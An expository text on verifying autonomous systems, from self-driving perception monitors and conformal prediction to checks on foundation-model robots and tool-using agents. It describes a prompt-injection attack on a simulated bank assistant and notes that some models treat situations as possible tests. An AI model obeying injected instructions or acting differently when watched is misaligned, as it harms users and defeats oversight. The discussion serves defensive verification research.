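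The domain described earlier, with twelve attributes of four values each, has almost 17 million possible combinations, too many to test in full, but only 1,056 pairs of values. Each test covers 66 pairs at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Such a set would include low sun on a wet road, but might not include those conditions with a cyclist ahead. It would also test most pairs only once or twice, which is too few times to estimate a failure rate well.

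Language models can write large numbers of scenarios to fill the gaps. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of these are invalid, with objects in unrealistic positions, impossible conditions or incomplete interactions, and that people often have to check them. If no controller could pass an invalid scenario, engineers may waste weeks on the failure or make the car brake unnecessarily. If the car passes an invalid scenario, the result inflates the coverage figure. Even a collection of valid scenarios is not a random sample of real traffic, so a thousand passes do not justify a bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate on real roads.

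### Situations nobody has met

Every coverage measure needs a list of situations, and an open environment contains some that are on no list. It is nevertheless possible to estimate how often they will turn up. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If engineers have recorded n encounters and sorted them into kinds, the probability that the next encounter will be of a new kind is approximately:

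N₁/n

After n encounters, the chance that the next one is of a new kind is about N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. This is because we can treat the next encounter like one removed at random from the n. Its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the only one of its kind, and the chance of picking such an encounter is N₁/n.

The formula works well when its assumptions hold. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds of situation, each with a probability of one in a million, so together they make up 0.1% of encounters. In 10,000 encounters, engineers can expect to see about ten of these kinds, almost all of them once. The estimate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%, which is correct even though the engineers don't know that the other 990 kinds exist.

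But the encounters have to be independent. If a car meets a street parade and logs it in three successive frames, the parade no longer counts as a kind of situation seen once. If every rare situation were logged three times like this, N₁, the number of kinds seen once, would be 0, and so would the estimate, while the true probability stayed at about 0.1%. Engineers can reduce this error by counting each event once, however many frames it fills. They also have to assume that future encounters come from the same source as past ones, so they can't use data from Phoenix to estimate how often a car will meet something new in a snowstorm.

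The choice of kinds is harder to fix. If the only categories are "vehicle", "person" and "other", engineers will soon have seen each of them many times, and the estimate drops to zero. The estimate is 100% if the categories are so detailed that every encounter is unique. A useful division would group situations that the car handles in the same way, but nobody knows in advance which differences affect a neural network. The colour of a parked vehicle looked irrelevant until VerifAI's search found the orange one. Software that sorts the encounters may also put an overturned trailer under "vehicle", so that engineers don't count it as new.

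The standard is also hard to meet. Human drivers have a serious crash about 0.21 times per million miles. If each mile counts as one encounter, a fleet that has driven 271 million miles can show that new kinds of situation are that rare only if it has seen at most 57 kinds exactly once. It has probably seen many more. Most new situations will be harmless, so they will cause serious crashes less often than they occur, but estimating how much less often requires knowing how the car will behave in situations that nobody has described.

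## Checking the assumptions while the agent runs

Engineers may not need to predict how a car will respond to every new kind of object if the car can detect that something is wrong and slow down. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the agent still behaves correctly or whether an assumption about it still holds. The proof for the braking car, for example, assumes a dry road and an over-reading of at most 2.25 m. Zheng and colleagues consider such checks essential because degraded sensors, shifts in the data and unforeseen surroundings can invalidate the assumptions engineers made at design time.

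### Domain monitors

The most direct check is whether the car is still inside its operational design domain. A car can read the time, its position and the outside temperature, but it cannot measure everything in the domain's definition, such as the road's grip before it brakes or the exact positions of other vehicles. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that takes a domain written in the scenario language Scenic and learns a monitor that uses only measurable variables. The monitor predicts whether the system is inside its domain or may be about to leave it. Researchers have demonstrated the method on simulated driving and on aircraft taxiing and landing.

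A measurable substitute never exactly matches the condition it replaces. If the domain excludes ice and the monitor uses air temperature, a limit of 3 °C will exclude many cold, dry roads, while a limit of −3 °C will miss black ice in the shade. A domain monitor also checks only the listed conditions, so it does not react to an overturned trailer if the list doesn't cover one.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

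Another kind of monitor compares each image with the training data. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* describes two such monitors for emergency braking in a simulated car. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error serves as a score for how unfamiliar an image is. The other uses a network that maps training images close to a central point, and it scores each new image by its distance from that point.

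The detector turns each score into a p-value, the share of stored familiar images that score at least as high. One low p-value is weak evidence, so the detector combines several. A simplified version multiplies together a factor of 0.5/√p for each p-value. If the images are familiar, the factor averages 1. A p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and ten in a row give a product of 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, which is strong evidence of something new.

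That evidence is as strong as it looks only if the frames are independent. A harmless but unusual shadow can produce ten low p-values in half a second. Koutsoukos acknowledges that successive frames are related and assumes that within a short window they differ mainly by random noise.

In a test on airport images, aircraft and ground vehicles were the familiar classes, and the detector had to flag people as unfamiliar. Its area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, so a random image of a person scored as less familiar than a random image of an aircraft or ground vehicle about 85% of the time. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images would catch only about 43% of the people.

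### The false-alarm problem

Even a much better detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose it flags 5% of familiar frames and 95% of unfamiliar ones, and 1 frame in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar. At 20 frames a second, it raises about one false alarm every second. In a million frames:

- 100 frames are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 frames are familiar, and the detector flags 49,995 of them.

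Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01% while the detection rate stayed the same. Even then, the car would have a false alarm about every nine minutes.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps filter out false ones if the errors are independent. Five false alarms in a row would then happen about once in 44 hours of driving. But the same shadow can cause all five, and the car travels 3 m between the first frame and the fifth, which is more than its 2.25 m margin. Uber's software in Tempe similarly waited a second before braking to guard against false alarms.

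### When unfamiliar inputs cannot be detected

A better detector cannot always solve the problem, because the training data contain only familiar examples. Ideally, a detector's error would approach the lowest possible value as the training set grows, whatever the unfamiliar data turn out to be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm achieves this in general if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. The van that may hide a child is an extreme case of overlap, because the image is the same whether or not a child is there.

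Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, the problem is learnable for detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this offers little practical reassurance. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, though they also prove positive results for narrower settings, such as images that differ clearly in content and style.

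Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe more cases in which detection can be learned. Suppose every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of data don't overlap and the probability density of either one varies smoothly. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have properties like these.

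For a car, the difficulty is choosing how to measure the distance between camera images. Measured pixel by pixel, shifting a lane marking slightly can change an image more than adding a small obstacle to the road. Engineers can instead compare the images' representations inside a trained network, where images with similar content lie close together. But a network that never learned about trailers may discard the features that distinguish a trailer from the road.

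Any detector that reduces an image to a single number will also miss some kinds of unfamiliar data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some unfamiliar data always has the same distribution of scores as the familiar data, so the detector flags it no more often than it flags familiar data. For example, a detector that scored images by average brightness could miss a grey trailer on a grey road.

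Updating the detector during use creates another problem. If more and more images look strange, the light may be changing harmlessly, or the car may be meeting something dangerous. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) constructs one case of each kind with identical unlabelled data. Any method that uses only those data must set the same threshold in both cases, so without labels or an additional assumption, it cannot both adapt to the harmless change and keep its full power to detect the dangerous one.

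### Estimates of a network's own uncertainty

Instead of adding a separate detector, engineers can make the perception network estimate its own uncertainty. There are three common ways to do this:

- **Ensembles.** Engineers train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their answers differ. Distances of 17.8, 18.0 and 18.3 m suggest less doubt than 12, 18 and 29 m.
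- **Bayesian networks.** Each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. The computer draws several sets of weights and compares the answers.
- **Evidential networks.** A single network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. It can distinguish "50%, after two observations" from "50%, after two thousand".

According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), many researchers regard ensembles as the best method in practice because they are easy to use and often give accurate, well-calibrated results. But every image has to pass through several networks. Evidential methods need only one pass, which is an advantage for a car that has 50 milliseconds to process each frame.

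However, the usual way of training evidential networks gives them no reason to represent epistemic uncertainty correctly. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, explain this with a coin. The learner has to output a distribution over θ, the probability of heads. Training compares θ with each result y, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and averages the squared error over the learner's distribution:

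average of (θ − y)² = (mean of θ − y)² + variance of θ

The variance represents the learner's doubt about θ. It can only add to the error, so training pushes it to zero. After one head and one tail, the best-scoring learner is completely certain that the coin is fair, just as it would be after a million of each. The data cannot correct this because they contain only the results of tosses, with no examples of how much doubt the learner should have.

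Developers usually add a penalty for too much certainty. The learner then reports some uncertainty, but the amount depends on how heavily the developer weights the penalty. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compared the results with a reference distribution, which describes how much the estimate would vary if the network learned from other samples of the same size. They concluded that the methods they examined for classification, regression and counts do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Some training losses depend only on the mean of the predicted distribution, so very different amounts of uncertainty can score equally well. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) is similarly critical.

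These estimates can still help detect unfamiliar inputs, as their users argue and Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge. The network only has to give unfamiliar inputs higher scores than familiar ones. Engineers can then choose a threshold from test images and count the false alarms, whatever the scores mean. This justifies using the score as an alarm once engineers have measured its error rates, but not as a probability in a risk calculation. Nobody knows whether the ranking will hold for images unlike those in the tests. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), which supports the evidential approach, also found that training evidential networks to resist manipulated images could fail because of the penalty's setting.

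### Conformal prediction

The conformal prediction described earlier for pedestrians' paths can also limit perception errors, without relying on the network's estimate of its own doubt. In the "split" version, engineers set aside n labelled examples that they did not use for training, and calculate an error score for each. They sort the scores and choose the one in position r:

r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

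Here α is the permitted chance that the limit fails, and the brackets mean "round up". If all orders of the n old scores and the score of a new example are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The chance that it is among the r smallest is therefore r/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only increase the chance that the limit holds.

Suppose the braking car's network over-reads the distance in nine calibration frames by these amounts, in metres, with negative numbers for under-readings:

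−0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, **1.8**, 3.1

For α = 0.2, r is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the limit is 1.8 m. If the network estimates 19 m in a new frame, the car can treat the obstacle as being 17.2 m away. This procedure is right at least 80% of the time. For 90%, the limit rises to 3.1 m. For 95%, r is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method gives no finite limit. A finite limit would require at least 19 frames.

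The guarantee is an average over frames, so it may offer little protection to a pedestrian at sunset. If four frames in five come from ordinary light, where the limit holds 95% of the time, and the rest from low sun, the limit could hold in only 20% of the low-sun frames and still reach 80% overall.

### When the controller changes the data

Exchangeability means that all orders of the data are equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition, but successive video frames generally do not. The condition also fails if engineers calibrate in dry weather and the car then drives in rain.

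The control loop can also break the assumption that calibration frames resemble those the car sees in operation, even if the weather stays the same. Suppose engineers collect the calibration frames with a car that brakes when the reading falls to 18 m. They then subtract 1.8 m from every reading, so the car starts braking at a raw reading of 19.8 m. Braking dips the nose and tilts the camera down. Because of the correction, the car sees obstacles 19 m away with a tilted camera, and the calibration set contains few such images.

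Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a taxiing system in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their calibration data represent an agent that acts at random, but the corrected agent visits different states. They suggest collecting new data with the corrected agent, recalibrating and repeating. Each round changes the agent again, and they leave open whether this process would establish the guarantee.

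In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating separately at each point of a grid. They take the largest error limit from any point and add an allowance for positions in between, so the resulting limit applies wherever the controller takes the vehicle within the grid.

They tested this on a simulated model racing car that estimates its position from 64 noisy laser measurements in a corridor 1.5 m wide. With α = 0.25, the position error was at most 0.34 m with a probability of at least 75%. The controller allowed for an error of 0.35 m and adjusted any command that might lead to a wall. In 100 runs of 30 seconds, the car stayed safe 93% of the time. With a similar controller that made no allowance for error in the estimates, the car stayed safe only 16% of the time.

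The 75% safety guarantee that Mitra and colleagues describe covers only the time from one control update to the next. Over m updates, it falls to 0.75ᵐ, which is under 6% after ten. The controller must update before the car can move more than 0.01 m, the difference between 0.35 m and 0.34 m. At the permitted top speed of about 1.4 m/s, the car covers that distance in 7 milliseconds, so a 30-second run has more than 4,000 updates and the guarantee for the whole run is practically zero. Guaranteeing 75% safety for the whole run would take roughly 14,000 calibration measurements at every grid point, but the entire calibration set had 12,500. The 93% is encouraging evidence from simulation, and it is so much higher than the guarantee because one bad estimate rarely causes a crash.

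Newer methods allow for some changes in the data. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calibrates object detectors for robots so that the guarantee still holds when the states the robot visits change. This addresses the feedback loop, but a new kind of environment can still invalidate the calibration.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the limit during operation, widening it after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each success. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this method to safe control. If the target is one miss in ten, each miss changes the setting nine times as much as each success, so the changes cancel out at the target rate. This controls the long-run average, but several misses may still occur together when the sun first hits the lens. The method also requires feedback on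 whether each prediction was right. A car that predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second can check one second later, but it has no such check on its estimate of the present distance.

### Working backwards from the reading

This problem is common to monitors of perception, because they have access to the perceived state while the requirement concerns the true one. A perception contract limits the network's reading for a given true distance. The car cannot check this directly because it doesn't know the true distance, which is why it needs the network.

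Engineers can still use the contract to work out what the car should do when they know how large the network's error can be. Suppose the network overestimates distance by at most 5 m in rain. When it reads 22 m, the obstacle could be as close as 17 m, so the car should brake at once even though the reading is above 18 m.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, correct perception errors in simulated cruise control. They trained a Bayesian network on 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states to generate, for each perceived state, a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. The corrected system is provably safe if the set always contains the true state and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

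The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception, but with the real perception networks only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the car crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of only 2.8%. In the remaining 12, the true state was sometimes outside the generated set. Nine of these 12 involved the same controller, so the benefit depends partly on how a controller responds to errors.

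On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At 20 frames a second, that would mean almost two misses a second. The other condition is harder to meet for steering than for braking. Braking hard for a near obstacle is still safe if the obstacle is further away, at least when nobody is close behind. But if the car could be at either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge may take it over the other.

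The set must also be small enough to be useful. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) points out that a set containing every possible state is never wrong but cannot guide a controller. Its training method therefore penalises large sets as well as errors. But inverting a contract does not check whether it still holds. If the network overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 8 m in a snowstorm, the car will subtract 5 m and its estimate will still be 3 m too far.

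### Shields that block actions

A shield blocks unsafe actions and lets the agent choose among the rest. Scarbro and colleagues first design a shield for their taxiing system assuming perfect perception. For each state and action, a model checker calculates the lowest possible probability of failure in the next few steps. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a threshold λ. During operation, conformal prediction supplies a set of possible states, and the shield permits only the actions it would permit in all of them.

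They prove that if perception is perfect and the agent has at least one permitted action in every state it reaches, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting they tested, this limit reaches 96% after 30 steps. Lowering the limit to 3% over the same 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.001. They have not yet proved a similar limit for imperfect perception.

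The results for imperfect perception come from a model that uses error rates measured on about 825 held-out simulated camera images. The agent was generally less likely to fail with the conformal shield than with a shield that relied on a single estimate of the state. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% reduced failures further but also enlarged the sets of possible states. If a set includes both edges of the taxiway, steering left is unsafe in one state and steering right in the other. Going straight may be unsafe in both if the aircraft could be pointing outwards. The shield then permits no action, and the agent is stuck. At the higher confidence levels, this happened so often that the agent completed fewer runs than with the single-estimate shield.

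Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck agent could take another picture, go straight, stop or alert a person, but they leave the choice outside the scope of their work.

### Stopping or handing over

Every monitor needs a fallback, which is what the agent does after an alarm. Zheng and colleagues list reduced autonomy, a restricted operating area, a request for human help and a switch to a more conservative controller. These options are sensible, but each relies on its own assumptions.

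Stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel full of smoke, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. A car that pulls over has to find the edge of the road and check for cyclists, possibly using the same camera that caused the alarm. A separate sensor such as radar helps if the same conditions do not affect it. The car can also plan an emergency stop while its perception still works, and follow that plan if the camera fails. When braking from 15 m/s, it needs to rely on the old plan for only two seconds, but a pedestrian can step into the road in that time.

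Handing over to a person takes longer than braking. If a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control, a car at 15 m/s travels 75 m, which is five times its stopping distance. The driver may also be distracted, like the operator in Tempe, who was looking at her phone. A handover can therefore help when the car has enough time before it reaches the edge of its domain, but it cannot replace emergency braking.

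False alarms can make a fallback worse than doing nothing. Suppose one in 100,000 unnecessary stops in traffic causes a crash, and ignoring a truly unfamiliar object causes a crash one time in 1,000. If only 0.2% of alarms are real, the crash risk from ignoring an alarm is 0.002 × 1/1,000, or 2 in a million. The risk from stopping is about 10 in a million, so the car would be safer if it ignored the detector. If half the alarms were real, the risk from ignoring one would be 500 in a million, and stopping would be much safer.

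Engineers can match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak alarm might make the car slow from 15 m/s to 12 m/s, which shortens its stopping distance from 15 m to 9.6 m and seldom endangers anyone. A stronger alarm might justify pulling off the road. Each response needs its own threshold. Engineers also have to test the whole sequence of alarm, decision and manoeuvre in the conditions that trigger it, because perception is least reliable then.

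## Verifying agents built on foundation models

The braking car's network performs one task and outputs one number. A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Some take camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" and output a robot's movements. Others operate software by calling tools, which are functions such as one that cancels a reservation.

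Agents built on foundation models are harder to verify. They have no fixed task, and the next user may ask for something the developers never considered, so engineers cannot work backwards to a limit like the 2.25 m that the braking car tolerates. A household robot may have no design domain narrower than "a home". Some requirements, such as an airline's refund policy, are often written only in ordinary language. The networks are also far too large for network verifiers. One of the software agents below runs on a model with 26 billion parameters, almost 200 times as many as the VGG16 image classifier.

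The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that demonstrations of such robots generally involve a limited set of tasks, short deployments or controlled surroundings. It finds no evidence that any robot has worked unattended for long across a broad, validated domain.

Researchers have responded by putting something smaller between the large network and the world, and verifying that instead.

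### A small module that makes the final choice

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) presents FEARL, a design that splits the agent into a controller and a safety module. The controller is a foundation model that turns the image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. The safety module uses this list and a few sensor readings to choose the action. For one indoor robot, the list has 12 numbers and the sensor is a laser scanner that measures 11 distances. The safety module has two layers of 32 neurons, or about 1,900 weights for this robot, so it is small enough to analyse.

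A safety property has this form:

for all s in R and all z in Z: S(s, z) is not in U

- s is the sensor reading, and R is a range of readings, such as "less than 0.3 m free straight ahead".
- z is the controller's list of numbers, and Z contains every list it could possibly output.
- S is the safety module, and U is the set of actions forbidden in R, such as "forward".

Because the property covers every z, it holds even if the foundation model misinterprets the instruction or detects a doorway that isn't there. The analysis assumes only that the model's outputs stay between −1 and 1.

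A verification tool divides the safety module's possible inputs into certified and uncertified regions. In the uncertified regions, a shield checks each action during operation and replaces unsafe ones. The tool relies on random sampling, so certification is weaker than proof. In simulation, Corsi and colleagues aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume was unsafe.

| Simulated task | Certified volume | Success, no shield | Success, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Steps overridden |
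|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D playground | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf robot model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0% | 0.74% |

The shield removed every violation but lowered the off-the-shelf model's success rate by 12 percentage points. Certified volume was a poor predictor of how often the shield would intervene. The off-the-shelf model had a larger certified volume than the custom controller, yet the shield overrode it nine times as often. Volume gives equal weight to all combinations of readings, but most combinations of 11 unrelated distances don't match any real room. A robot may spend much of its time in a small part of the volume, so even the 0.5% could matter more than it seems.

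Corsi and colleagues also ran a version of the indoor system on a real wheeled robot without retraining it. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. It reached its goal 61.1% of the time either way. The shield probably helped, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%.

The guarantee is about sensor readings, so, like the pedestrian rule, it may not hold for the true state. The 11 beams are spread over 180°, so neighbouring beams are roughly 30 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a table leg can fit between them. The outdoor robot's safety module receives only the controller's list and the robot's position and heading. Its properties keep the robot inside its area but do not protect a person standing there.

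Some harms cannot be expressed in terms of distance. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that a robot should not put down near the edge of a table. Handing someone the wrong medicine is another. Preventing such harms requires information about what an object is, and in FEARL only the unverified foundation model has that information.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

A plan can include what the objects are, and engineers can check it without analysing the network that proposed it. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, do this with Lean, a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. Their system works in five steps:

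1. Perception software measures the scene. Uncertain quantities, such as the position or mass of a cup, become intervals instead of single numbers.
2. A language model writes constraints in Lean. They state the goal, the relevant physics and the robot's limits, but not how to move.
3. An ordinary search program looks for a movement that satisfies the constraints.
4. A verifier checks the movement against every constraint, for all values in the intervals and for small errors in execution. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, can confirm the result.
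5. The robot carries out the movement once, and the system updates its intervals.

If Θ is the set of scenes that the intervals allow and F(θ) is the set of valid movements in scene θ, a certified movement belongs to F(θ) for every θ in Θ.

For example, a gripper that pinches a cup from two sides holds it only if 2μN ≥ mg, where μ is the friction coefficient, N is the force of each finger, m is the cup's mass and g is the acceleration of gravity. Suppose N is 15 N, μ is between 0.2 and 0.5, and m is between 0.32 and 0.40 kg. In the worst case, friction can support 2 × 0.2 × 15 = 6 N and the cup weighs 0.40 × 9.81 = 3.9 N, so the inequality holds for every combination of μ and m in these ranges.

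Now suppose the cup contains water that the camera missed, and its mass is really 0.8 kg. The cup then weighs 7.8 N and will slip if the friction is near the bottom of its range. The verifier still certifies the grip, and the proof is still correct, because it covers only cups of up to 0.40 kg. Fan and colleagues state that a certificate does not cover whether the intervals contain the true scene, whether the robot follows its commands, whether the constraints hold between the checked points, or whether contact obeys the chosen laws.

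The language model is another source of error. It identifies the detected objects, sets the width of each interval and selects the constraints. If it omits "do not knock over the glass next to the cup", no later step adds it. When no plan passes, the model may gather more evidence or revise its intervals and most of its constraints, but not the goal. Narrowing an interval makes a plan easier to certify, even if the evidence doesn't justify the narrower interval.

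The system performs well despite these gaps. On three tabletop tasks with a real arm, it completed 13 of 15 attempts, while the model GPT-6 Astra completed 5 when controlling the arm directly. On the simulated benchmark LIBERO-PRO, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 48% of cases when it chose movements itself and in 95% when it wrote constraints and could replan once. It succeeded in 61.5% when it wrote constraints but could not replan, so much of the gain came from looking again after the first movement.

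On another benchmark, RoboDojo, the robot ran only plans that Lean's kernel had certified, and it completed 73.8% of 420 episodes. The remaining 26.2% include episodes in which no plan passed the check.

Fan and colleagues also used the constraints to judge 30 recorded movements, half of them successful, before replaying them. LEAP judged all 30 correctly, and GPT-6 Astra judged 2 correctly. Random guessing would get about 15 right, so GPT-6 Astra probably made some systematic error, and the comparison is a poor measure of how hard the judgements were.

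Robotics papers also use "verifier" for something much weaker. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026), a verifier is a small network that scores several candidate movements and picks the one with the highest score. This raised success rates by 6 to 18 percentage points. But the scores only rank the candidates, so if all of them are dangerous, the robot still carries out one of them.

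### Enforcing written rules on tool calls

A software agent acts through tool calls, which a program can intercept. *AgentSpec* (2025) defines a rule by the event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Writing such rules by hand takes work because company policies are usually in prose.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns the prose into rules automatically. A language model reads each clause five times and proposes rules, a program checks every proposal for structural faults, and a majority vote removes unstable ones. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights when the ticket is basic economy. While the agent runs, a gate applies the rules without a language model. It uses only facts from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent cannot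 get past it by claiming that the user agreed.

The structural checks matter because a gate enforces a rule even if it is absurd. The language model turned one clause, which required the agent to authenticate customers first, into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have succeeded. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the rules proposed for an airline and 13% of those proposed for a shop.

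Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service conversations from the benchmark τ²-bench. They measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| Domain | Gate | Changes to the database | Violations | Violation rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 39.2% |
| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 47.6% |
| Shop | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 52.4% |
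| Shop | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 50.2% |

With the gate, the airline agent changed the database only a third as often but completed at least as many tasks, so the gate did not simply stop it from working. The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy, because most blocked calls lacked the customer's confirmation. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, but the reduction with the gate is still large.

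### Where the meaning escapes the rule

The remaining violations show that translating prose into rules can lose some requirements. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 were of two clauses for which the system had produced no rule. Another clause requires the agent to list the details of an action before asking for confirmation. The gate can detect the customer's "yes", but Yu and colleagues did not find a way to check automatically whether the agent had listed the details. Without those details, a customer who agrees to "the change we discussed" may have a different change in mind.

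A rule can also have the opposite of its intended meaning. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The system produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught it by replaying old conversations, in which it would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

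The hardest cases involve identical calls that mean different things. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a bill. Yu and colleagues tested a defense against such attacks on a simulated bank assistant, using a policy they wrote that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before. The attackers' success rate fell from 46.5% to zero in 288 trials. But in 8 trials the agent redirected the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy permits. The policy also blocked a genuine request to pay a bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. A call to pay a new account named in a document looks the same whether or not the document is trustworthy.

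*VeriGuard* (2025) formally verifies the code that enforces a policy, but in its experiments a language model fills in the code's inputs during operation. If the model wrongly reports that the customer has confirmed an action, the verified code will allow it. Verifying the code more thoroughly would not prevent this, because the error is in the input.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found much less benefit from gates in the same two τ²-bench domains. Without gates, agents changed the database in 11.1% of episodes when they should have made no change. Three kinds of gate did not reduce this rate significantly. In the cases Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they received a summary that omitted the order's status and the customer's authentication. The two studies count different things, since many of the violations in *NOMOS* were changes that needed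 only a confirmation. But both results suggest that the facts a gate receives limit how well it works.

Im also asked a language model to judge finished conversations, as companies often do when they have no answer key. Human reviewers had confirmed forbidden changes in 11 episodes, but the judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when it had the policy. It gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred. However, the program used the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a deployed service does not have that key.

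### Guaranteed Safe AI

FEARL, LEAP and NOMOS each check one kind of property. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a guarantee for the whole system, including its effects on the world. It has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
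- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The AI itself can remain a black box. It proposes an action, and the action reaches the world only if the verifier approves it.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is not enough for powerful systems, because testers can miss serious failures and the conditions of use change. Some models also often treat their situation as a possible test, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

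The proposal allows the world model to be wrong sometimes. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the system is safe for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this bound to reach 99% over an hour of driving, or 72,000 steps, ε can be at most about 1 in 7 million.

By the rule of three, showing that ε is that small would take about 300 hours of driving in which the world model never failed, assuming failures are independent. The guarantee would therefore still depend on test driving. But the driving would test the world model rather than the AI, so much of the evidence could still apply when the company replaced the AI with a new version.

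### The dispute, tried on the braking car

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers several objections from Andrew Dickson. He argues that a proof applies to a simplified model, that the physical world has no complete model, and that nobody can measure its starting conditions in enough detail. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Formal verification showed that its software was free of certain bugs, but not that the landing would succeed.

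Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies that a world model can be inexact as long as it is true. For example, a model that only specifies that the temperature stays below 50 degrees can support a proof without predicting the exact temperature. She also proposes limiting the AI to well-understood tasks and switching to a simpler backup controller when observations contradict the model.

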